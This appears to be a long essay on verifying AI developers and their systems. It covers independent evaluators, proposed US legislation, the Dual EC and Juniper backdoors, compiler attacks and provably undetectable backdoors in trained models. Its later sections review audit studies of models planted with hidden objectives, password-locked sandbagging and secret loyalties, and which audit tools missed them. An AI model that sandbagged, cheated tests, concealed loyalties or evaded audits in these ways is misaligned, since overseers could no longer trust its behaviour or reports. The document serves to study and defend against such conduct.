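Readers cannot easily check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bostrom feared that kind of speed-up, but a company that only wanted to protect its profits would give the same explanation, and an outsider cannot tell which motive mattered more.

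METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are and can ask Anthropic about them.

Inspection also revealed a discrepancy between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company wrote publicly that AI was making the research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and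 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The discrepancy was small and there is no sign of fraud, but only someone who had read both versions could have noticed it.

Volkswagen's cheating came out after an employee ignored the company's script and told a regulator how the cars behaved. OpenAI's terms would make a similar disclosure harder to publish. If an OpenAI engineer made one to Apollo, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

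The rule against publishing results on internal-only models leaves a more serious gap. A secret loyalty in the system that trains a company's future models could matter more than one in a public chatbot, and outsiders have no other way to examine such a system. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so its warnings would reach people who oversee the company, but the public would have to trust the committee to act on them.

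### Independence, competence and the power to be heard

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with ties as close as those Gyges describes would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

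Money creates a similar problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, though it received free use of the company's models, and Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An inspector may also hope to be bought by a company it inspects. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down, but the owners of another small firm might find it hard to criticise a company that could make them rich.

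METR's conduct so far suggests that close ties have not silenced it. It has told the public how much Anthropic redacted and suggested more informative wording for one of the company's claims. In May, METR (2026) also published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report's section on the danger of a model automating AI research. It explained how the versions differed and promised another review if Anthropic changed the public report in ways that materially affected METR's opinions.

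The other two objections are harder to answer. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks can investigate one question, but they cannot watch everyone who might alter a model. They also need the right skills. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent for easy comparison of their results. An evaluator who tests a model in isolation may also miss what it can do when a company connects it to better software.

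A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor for being difficult, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. A company that has done nothing wrong loses little by letting inspectors stay, but one with a secret to protect could narrow their access before they found it, and the public might learn only that the arrangement had changed.

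Secrets can also leak from inspectors. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems this year. In March attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but described both incidents as near-misses. If a developer and four inspecting organisations each had an independent 2 percent chance of losing the same secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10 percent. OpenAI reduces this risk by having Transluce's staff work on OpenAI's premises and devices, though this also gives OpenAI more control over how they work.

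### Bills before Congress

A law could give inspectors authority that a company cannot withdraw. The news outlet Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes three major proposals before members of the US Congress in early December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

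The proposals differ in how much power they would give the regulator. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Requiring approval only before release would not be enough to deal with secret loyalties in models that a company uses only internally.

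The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government the creators' knowledge, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and Anthropic expected its rivals to catch up with Mythos sooner than that.

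AI companies are trying to shape these rules. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a version of the FRONTIER Act with some provisions tougher and others softer. He did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company's experts may well know best what an inspector should look for, but there are also things they would rather an inspector did not examine.

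Government evaluators would solve the problem of revocable access, but a president who wanted AI systems loyal to him could appoint evaluators who would overlook that loyalty, or use what the evaluators learned to take control of the best models. That danger would be smaller if nonprofit inspectors also kept their access and the government's evaluators also reported to Congress. A plotter would then have to deceive or win over several groups that answer to different people.

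### What a developer could publish anyway

Much of a specification would not help anyone build a weapon or overtake a rival. A developer could publish how it intends a model to behave, every version of its system prompt, and which people or committees can change them. This fits Bostrom's view of openness about goals. The developer could also list the actions an agent's software permits, so customers would know the most harm a disloyal model could do.

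A company could also be more open about its internal-only models. A legislator would want to know that eleven people at a company can use its best model without supervision, and a rival would gain almost nothing from learning this. Publishing exactly what such a model can do is riskier, because news of a breakthrough may make competitors hurry. METR's report suggests a compromise in which the public gets a rough estimate of progress and inspectors see the evidence.

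A developer could describe the sources of its training data and how it chose them, while withholding private records and instructions for making dangerous viruses. It could publish security flaws once the owners of the affected systems had fixed them. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that a good misuse filter should still work after everyone has read its rules. Current filters might not, so there is a case for showing their rules only to inspectors until the filters improve.

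The case for secrecy is clearest for the weights of the most dangerous models. A developer that kept its weights secret could still publish a new fingerprint whenever it changed them. Inspectors could use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer was still running the version they had examined, and it would not reveal how the model worked. A similar check could have exposed Tipton's change to the Wisconsin lottery generator.

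## Whether a published design can hide something only its authors can use

A fingerprint can show that a system has not changed since inspectors examined it, but not that it was free of backdoors at the time. Creators who build a backdoor into the design itself could publish every line and let anyone check the running system against the specification. Careful readers might realize that a backdoor was possible but have no way to learn whether anyone could use it.

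In June 2006, the US standards agency NIST published Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers. The specification set out every step of the calculation and two constants, P and Q, but did not explain where the constants came from. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output.

Encryption depends on random numbers because a key is only useful if nobody can guess it. A computer collects a small amount of unpredictable data, and a generator uses it to produce as many numbers as the computer needs. The generator has an internal state, which it updates by a fixed rule, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output. Some outputs are public. For example, when a browser connects to a website, the two exchange some random numbers openly and use others to make their secret key. Someone who could work back from a public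 number to the state could therefore calculate the key and read the rest of the conversation.

### A toy version

Dual EC calculates with points on an elliptic curve, but the trick also works with whole numbers if every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Suppose a published specification contains the constants Q = 5 and P = 10. When the secret state is s, the generator outputs Qˢ and moves to the state Pˢ.

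From state 4, the generator outputs 5⁴ = 625, which leaves a remainder of 4. (It is a coincidence that this equals the state.) It then moves to state 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18. The designer alone knows that P = Q³, since 5³ = 125 leaves 10. She sees the output 4 and cubes it to get 64, which leaves 18. Now she knows the new state and can predict the next output, 5¹⁸, which leaves 6. She can continue like this for as long as the generator runs:

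| Secret state | Public output | Output cubed, which gives the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5⁴ = 4 | 4³ = 18 |
| 18 | 5¹⁸ = 6 | 6³ = 9 |
| 9 | 5⁹ = 11 | 11³ = 20 |

Cubing works because the order of the exponents makes no difference: (Qˢ)³ = (Q³)ˢ = Pˢ.

At this size the secret gives its holder no advantage, because a reader who suspects something can find it by calculating the powers of 5, which are 5, 2, 10 and so on. She reaches P on the third try, and no choice of P would take more than 22.

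The real Dual EC uses a curve called P-256, which has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and adds a point to itself repeatedly instead of multiplying a number by itself. The secret is the number d for which P = dQ. The best publicly known method of finding d takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, so a million computers each performing a trillion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. The designer avoids this work by choosing d first and calculating a constant from it, which takes a fraction of a second.

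The real generator also drops 16 of the 256 bits of the point coordinate it releases as each output, so someone who knows d has to try 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values for the missing bits. About half of these match no point on the curve, and a little more output identifies the right one. The Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, tested this attack by replacing Q with a constant whose secret they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to find the state.

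### What readers could and could not find out

Some number d must exist for any choice of P and Q on this curve, so readers could prove that the backdoor had a key without being able to prove that anyone held it.

NIST's published documents did not say that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, had supplied Dual EC. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the standard's two named authors, asked a colleague where Q came from. The paper *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the reply, which said that Q was in essence a public key made from "some random private key". That private key opens the backdoor. The colleague added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

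Other people noticed the problem before the standard was final. Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had found it by January 2005 and applied for a patent on both using the backdoor and avoiding it. Niels Ferguson reported it to a standards committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way". NIST then added an appendix that explained how users could generate their own constants, but recommended against doing so. Products that used their own constants could not get government certification.

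In August 2007 Shumow and Ferguson described the attack at a cryptography conference. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, because they did not know whether the designer had the secret number. They suggested discarding much more of each output, or generating a new random Q for every copy of the generator. When Bruce Schneier publicised the problem in November, NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and kept Dual EC in the standard. No critic could have supplied such evidence, because knowing the secret number leaves no trace in the specification or the output.

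In September 2013 newspapers reported on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of its software libraries. Dozens of commercial libraries included Dual EC, although cryptographers had assumed that nobody would choose a generator thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

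NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC. In April 2014, almost seven years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, it removed the method from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST, 2014).

Nobody has publicly produced the secret number. But in April 2014 a team that included Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen posted a demonstration of how to break a real system after generating their own constants. With those constants in one version of RSA's library, 16 processors could break a connection in less than three seconds. In May, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said incorrectly that nobody had met his challenge to critics to do this. He also said he had expected no one else to use such a slow generator.

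A published revision may also have helped whoever had the key. In the 2006 version, users could mix fresh input into the state, which often broke the link between one output and the next state. In March 2007 NIST added a step that restored the link. Its official purpose was to protect the latest random number if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have achieved this.

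### The Juniper incident

Others may later gain access to a backdoor that only its authors could use at first. In 2008, Juniper Networks added Dual EC to the software of its firewalls, which also encrypted traffic between offices. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the company's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor, but that the Pentagon, a major customer, had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Bloomberg's sources were a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees. The Pentagon would not discuss its dealings with the company.

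As precautions, Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's and meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needs. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that neither precaution gave customers real assurance. Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q, so outsiders cannot rule out that somebody knew the matching secret. The second generator never ran in the default configuration, because two routines shared a counter and one of them set it to its final value before the other could start. A laboratory certified the product with this bug in it, and several experienced researchers missed the bug at first, even though they knew the routine probably contained one.

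In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's network and replaced its Q with their own. Almost the only other thing they changed was the expected answer in a self-test, which would otherwise have failed. Customers received the altered software as an official release, and anyone who knew the new secret number could decrypt their traffic. Juniper did not discover the change until 2015. Bloomberg attributes the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposes "malicious attacks on China in the absence of conclusive evidence".

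Testing the output could not have exposed the swap, because the numbers looked just as random with the new constant as with the old one. Juniper itself assured customers in 2013 that the firewalls used its own constant, when they were using the intruders'.

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) said the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided by" Dual EC. That may be true of how the hackers got in, but Dual EC made their access far more useful. According to Checkoway and colleagues, adding a comparable backdoor to a program without one usually takes extensive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice. Juniper's code already contained a generator that could serve as a backdoor, so the intruders only had to change constants in it.

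Giving a trusted few a secret way into a system is risky even if they never misuse or lose their key, because somebody else may replace it. The NSA calls such access "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us".

### Constants chosen by a checkable rule

Certicom's patent application described a remedy for Dual EC. The designer picks an arbitrary piece of text, calculates its hash, and uses the result as a coordinate of Q. She cannot start from a secret number and arrive at a matching Q, because that would require finding a text with a particular hash. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that she followed the rule. The colleague who answered Kelsey seems to have meant a method like this when he said the NSA had rejected another way to generate Q.

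NIST had already used such a rule for the elliptic curves it published in 2000, which include P-256 and help secure much of the web. The NSA supplied a number called a seed for each curve, and the seed's hash determined part of the curve's equation. Readers could check the hash, but the NSA never explained how it chose the seeds. Some people suspected the agency had tried different seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

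Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, stresses that these seeds are not the Dual EC constants. Suspicion about the seeds also required a bigger assumption, because a secret number that breaks Dual EC certainly exists, whereas a rigged curve would need a kind of weakness that outside mathematicians had failed to find in 25 years.

The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had generated the NIST elliptic curve seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found the real origin in under half an hour. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the answer as "It's just timestamps". *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee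 who set the problem had not mentioned the joke.

Somebody started drand48, an ordinary random number generator, with the time on the computer's clock. A program took 20 bytes at a time from its output, tried them as a seed, and moved on if the resulting curve was unsuitable. For P-256, that time was 1:52:34 a.m. Universal Time on August 16, 1997. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

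This leaves the NSA far too little choice to have rigged the curves. Suppose it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time. It would have had

2 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 × 16 ≈ 1 billion

options, or about 2³⁰. The most specific method that critics had proposed for finding a hypothetical weak curve relied on 2⁷⁰ possible seeds, about a trillion times as many. One detail is still unexplained, which is that the program produces roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover this.

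The curves were sound all along, but Robinson (2026) notes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that such doubts reduce trust in the systems people depend on. A few lines about the clock and the generator in the original standard would have prevented the doubts.

A rule's author must also have little freedom in choosing the rule. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses how easily a dishonest author could get a weak curve accepted, and concludes that this depends on what the public will accept as a good reason for choosing a curve. Suppose a rule involves 20 decisions, such as whether to begin with the digits of π or of √2, and each has two defensible answers. The author can then choose among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rules that all look natural. If she knows of a weakness that affects one curve in a million, she has about a 65 percent chance of finding a rule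 that produces a weak curve.

Several organisations that distrust each other can avoid this by choosing the constant together. Each picks a random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, they reveal the numbers, add them up and put the total into the rule. If at least one of them chose at random and kept its number secret until then, the others could not have controlled the total. They need to agree beforehand what happens if one of them refuses to reveal its number. Otherwise, the last to reveal could force a new draw by refusing whenever it disliked the result.

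### Clean source code, dishonest program

Explaining every constant still does not guarantee that the program matches its published source code. A program called a compiler translates source code into the machine code that computers run, which very few people can read. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compromised compiler could plant a backdoor that appears in neither the program's source code nor the compiler's.

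Thompson's compiler detected when it was compiling the program that checks users' passwords, and made that program also accept a password of his own. An inspector could still have found this trick by reading the compiler's source code, so he added a second. The compiler also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself, and inserted both tricks into that version. He could then delete them from the source code, because compiling the clean source with the existing compiler would produce another compiler that contained them.

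David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect this, which he called diverse double-compiling and described most fully in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose an inspector distrusts compiler A but has its source code. She first translates that source with an unrelated compiler, B. The resulting compiler, C, should do the same job as A, although its machine code differs because B translates differently. She then uses C to translate A's source code again. If A has not been tampered with, the result should be identical to the file A produces when it translates its own source. A difference of even one bit is a reason to investigate.

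B can have flaws as long as it contains no tricks aimed at A, which is likely if strangers wrote it years earlier for another purpose. The method works only if the same source and settings always produce the same file, and many software projects need extra work to achieve that. It also shows only that the machine code matches the source. Juniper's intruders changed the source code itself, so the check would have passed even though customers were running the wrong constant.

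### Backdoors in trained models

An AI model has no source code that specifies its behaviour, so an inspector cannot make this comparison. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible black-box test will find. They also proved, under such assumptions, that for some simple kinds of model even full access to the weights and training data does not help an inspector find the backdoor.

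The theorem means that no practical set of trial questions can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. It does not show that anyone has used such a backdoor to hide a secret loyalty in a large language model.

Later work offers a way to disable some backdoors without finding them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan do this for tasks where a user can work out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions. Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3 and give the remainder after division by 23, but its trainer has made it answer wrongly when the input is 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 5, and asks about 12 (7 + 5) and 5 instead. The model correctly answers 13 and 15. The difference is −2, which is equivalent to 21 modulo 23, the right answer for 7. The user gets this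 answer without asking the question that triggers the backdoor or needing to know that the backdoor exists.

Of the 23 random numbers she could have picked, only 0 and 7 would have made her ask about 7. If she repeats the procedure several times and takes the most common answer, she will almost always be right. But this defence works only for tasks with a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody knows how to recover a model's honest advice about a supplier by subtracting its answers to two random questions.

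Checkable constants can also prevent some backdoors in models. In one of the 2022 constructions, the trainer draws the model's supposedly random starting numbers from a rigged source that looks ordinary, much as the NSA could have chosen Q. That backdoor would fail if she had to take the numbers from a public source she did not control, but she could still plant another through the training data.

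### What would bind the authors

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system's users to keep a secret key, but Dual EC had a second key that belonged to its designer. Publishing a design constrains its creators only if the specification lets a stranger rebuild the system and get the same result without taking any number on trust. The specification should state the rule behind each constant, who chose the rule and when, and which candidates they rejected. It should also give the reason for every later change, because a revision can introduce a weakness as easily as the original design can.

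Users also need to be able to act on what they read. An appendix to the Dual EC standard described how to replace the constants, but a company that did so would lose its government certification. A better standard would allow certification of products that use newly generated constants, provided their makers publish how they generated them.

For software, the specification has to include the source code, the exact compiler version and all the settings, so that independent groups can build the program and compare their files. Somebody must then compare those files with the ones customers receive.

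Rebuilding an AI model would require the training data in its original order, the training software and the source of every random choice. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a large training run, and small differences between computers can change the resulting weights. If the developer saved the weights at regular intervals, inspectors could instead repeat the training for a sample of those intervals. If the developer falsified 100 of 10,000 intervals, inspectors who repeat 200 at random have about an 87 percent chance of checking at least one false interval (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 2 percent.

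A developer who hid the backdoor in the training data could publish that data unaltered. Every interval would pass the check, because the published data did produce the weights. Inspectors would still have to find a few harmful examples among trillions or detect their effect inside the model.

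## How far outsiders can close the gap in understanding AI models

To find a backdoor in an AI model, an inspector can search the training data, test the model's behaviour or look for traces inside the network. The developer's staff can do all three whenever they like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes other things that developers know and outsiders usually don't, including which safety problems came up during development and how a model did in internal tests. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

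Knowing about a system's past problems is more useful than it may seem, because testers then know what to check. Suppose an early version of a purchasing agent recommended one supplier suspiciously often, and the developer retrained it until the habit seemed to disappear. The developer's staff would know to check whether it was really gone. An outsider testing the finished agent would have thousands of possible faults to consider and might never check for this one.

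Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep details of their training data private, such as protecting intellectual property and security. But secrecy can also hide questionable practices, such as using copyrighted material without a licence. Outsiders can't check for these by building the same model, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, repeating the largest training run two years from now would cost about 12 times (3.5²) as much as repeating this year's.

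Researchers have begun to measure how much these disadvantages matter by planting a secret in a model and asking people who do not know it to find it.

### Audits by people who do not know the secret

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores by cheating and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* recounts that asking the model directly did not work under realistic conditions, but researchers could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, which break up the activity inside a network into features that people can often name.

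That is encouraging for outsiders, but the exercise involved only one secret and four teams. It also did not test whether the teams would report a secret in a model that had none. Real inspectors have to avoid such false alarms, because a developer will stop listening to an inspector who raises them often.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is during tests. A company leader who wanted the government to underestimate his best model would want it to sandbag. The study also included models that were not sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, and divided into two teams.

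One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team could give any of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors had to decide which models were hiding their abilities. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception inside the models. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly. They had accused all three honest models and missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities.

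The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and this time they classified two of the five correctly. Coin tosses would get two or fewer right half the time, so even with the extra time and access, the team did no better than guessing.

Permission to train the models was more useful than the score suggests. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full ability, which is how the auditors caught the one they had missed. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. That might not matter to a government that only wants to know what a model can do, since it would still learn the model's real ability. It would need either the developer's permission to train the model or a copy of the weights.

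Taylor and colleagues point out that one auditing team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few for any statistical guarantee. They also note that models with passwords may be easier to restore than models that learn to sandbag on their own.

### What different kinds of access add

People cannot repeat an audit once they have learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them compare tools on the same models many times. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They also trained all the models against confessing.

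The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The table compares ordinary chat with four of the tools the researchers added to it.

| What the agent could use | Access it needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | About what a person has in a chat window | 35.5% |
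| Chat, plus a tool that starts the model's answers for it in many different ways | Control over the first words of an answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write the user's messages | Control over the markers that separate the speakers | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue many different pieces of plain text | The ability to send text without the chat format | 58.0% |
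| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model towards honesty from inside | The ability to change activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods, but they still need more access than a chat window provides. A company that sells access to its model decides whether to allow this.

Access to the techniques was not enough on its own. In each of these three tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and passed the results to the agent. When the agent had to use the same techniques without that help, it succeeded about 35 percent of the time, no more often than with chat alone. It never tried to make the model continue plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could have.

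Tools that examined the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Sometimes the agent had good evidence but could not interpret it. For example, one model cheated at programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The tools detected features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

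Whether the agent finds a behaviour can depend heavily on a single tool. The agent rarely discovered by chatting that a model favoured Anthropic's researchers, and none of the internal tools helped. When another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and in one version of the model the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts.

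These averages probably overstate how well auditors would do against a dishonest developer, who would choose the version that is hardest to audit. In that version, the model learned the behaviour from examples of it rather than from documents describing it, and had the stronger training against confessing. The agent's average success rate across all tools on that version was only 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an inspector who made one correct accusation and nine false ones would not have proved much. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often auditors would accuse a model that had none.

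Results may also improve, because a more capable agent might use the tools more skilfully, and because Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and software so that anyone can try to improve on them. But they planted each behaviour with a small amount of extra training, and such behaviours may leave clearer traces than ones that develop over a whole training run.

The auditors in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* missed narrow secret loyalties unless they already knew whom the model served, and usually missed them even then. For such loyalties, Tom Davidson's January 2026 assessment for Forethought looks too optimistic. He wrote that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at the time, though this might change as models became better at keeping secrets.

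### What a sample can show

Access to the training data can make an auditor's task much easier. Suppose somebody has tampered with 3 percent of the training examples. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent,

and an auditor could probably read the sample in a day.

An auditor who can only talk to the finished model is much less likely to notice tampering. If the tampering makes the model misbehave in one conversation in a million, she has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it in 10,000 test conversations, and she would need about 3 million for a 95 percent chance.

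The auditor must also recognise a tampered example when she reads it. If she recognises half of them, her chance of finding one in the sample of 100 falls from 95 to 78 percent, and if she recognises one in twenty, to 14 percent. An example in which the model recommends a certain supplier and gives sensible reasons looks like any other good answer. Researchers have also passed traits from one model to another through data that seemed innocuous. Still, in the research on narrow secret loyalties, checking the data did reveal tampered examples, although the checks became less precise as those examples became rarer.

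An attacker may also need to poison far less than 3 percent of the training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites a finding that about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor during the first stage of training, in models with up to 13 billion weights. If those 250 were among a billion documents, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including one. An auditor would have to read about 12 million documents for a 95 percent chance of coming across one.

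No person can read that much, but an AI model can. The main difficulty is then false alarms. If the model wrongly flags one harmless document in 10,000, it will flag about 1,200 harmless documents along with the three or so tampered ones in the sample. A person could check these in a few weeks if she could tell tampered documents from harmless ones.

An auditor with all the training data does not have to sample it at random. A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so she could search for the names of the company's executives and start with the documents that mention them. This is one of the strongest reasons to give inspectors the data itself instead of a summary. Searching for names would not help if the attacker found a way to plant the loyalty without naming anyone.

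### Proofs that an AI model can write

For ordinary software, AI tools may let outsiders rely on code without reading it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Proofs like these used to take experts years to write, so few projects could afford them.

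Claude wrote the proofs in a formal language, and a separate program checked every step, so a user does not have to trust Claude or be able to follow its reasoning. This matters because the proofs are a billion lines long, according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026).

The proofs grew out of a common kind of test, in which programmers write a small program that passes input to a library, run it on huge numbers of random inputs and see whether it crashes. They can't try every input, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ that are 100 bytes long, but a proof can cover them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that 239 such test programs will finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their own internal checks.

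The guarantee covers only those test programs, so a programmer who uses a library in some other way may still make it crash. It also assumes that the real computer behaves like the proofs' mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Keles adds that the program that checks the proofs might contain a mistake, and that earlier verified systems had bugs despite years of expert review. He wants people to say which properties of the software have been proved instead of calling it "verified".

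The choice of which property to prove matters most when the creator is dishonest. Claude's proofs concern the machine code that computers run, so users do not have to trust the compiler, and a backdoor inserted by the compiler, like Ken Thompson's, would be in the code under examination. But a program can accept a secret password without crashing, so it would pass. Eddie Tipton's lottery generator would probably have passed too, because it finished normally on every day of the year. To catch him, someone would have had to ask for a proof that the winning numbers did not depend on the date. No such proof could have existed for his code, and failing to find one would have been a good reason to look closer.

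Outsiders who use these proofs have to understand a statement about the code, which is usually much shorter than the code itself. They should not leave the choice of statement to the creators. The method has no obvious use for checking an AI model's judgement, because nobody knows how to write "gives honest advice about suppliers" as a mathematical formula. It could still apply to the ordinary software around a model, for example to prove that an agent can never spend more than its daily limit.

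### Tools that reach outsiders late

AI models can find things that people have failed to find for years. One discovered the origin of the curve seeds, but only Anthropic could use that model. How much such models help outsiders depends on how soon outsiders get access to them.

An open-weight model is the safest choice for an independent auditor, because no company can watch how she uses it or take it away. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models lag behind closed ones by checking how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

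The lag seems longer in computer security, which is closer to the work of looking for hidden features in code. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives 4 to 7 months for two other open models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

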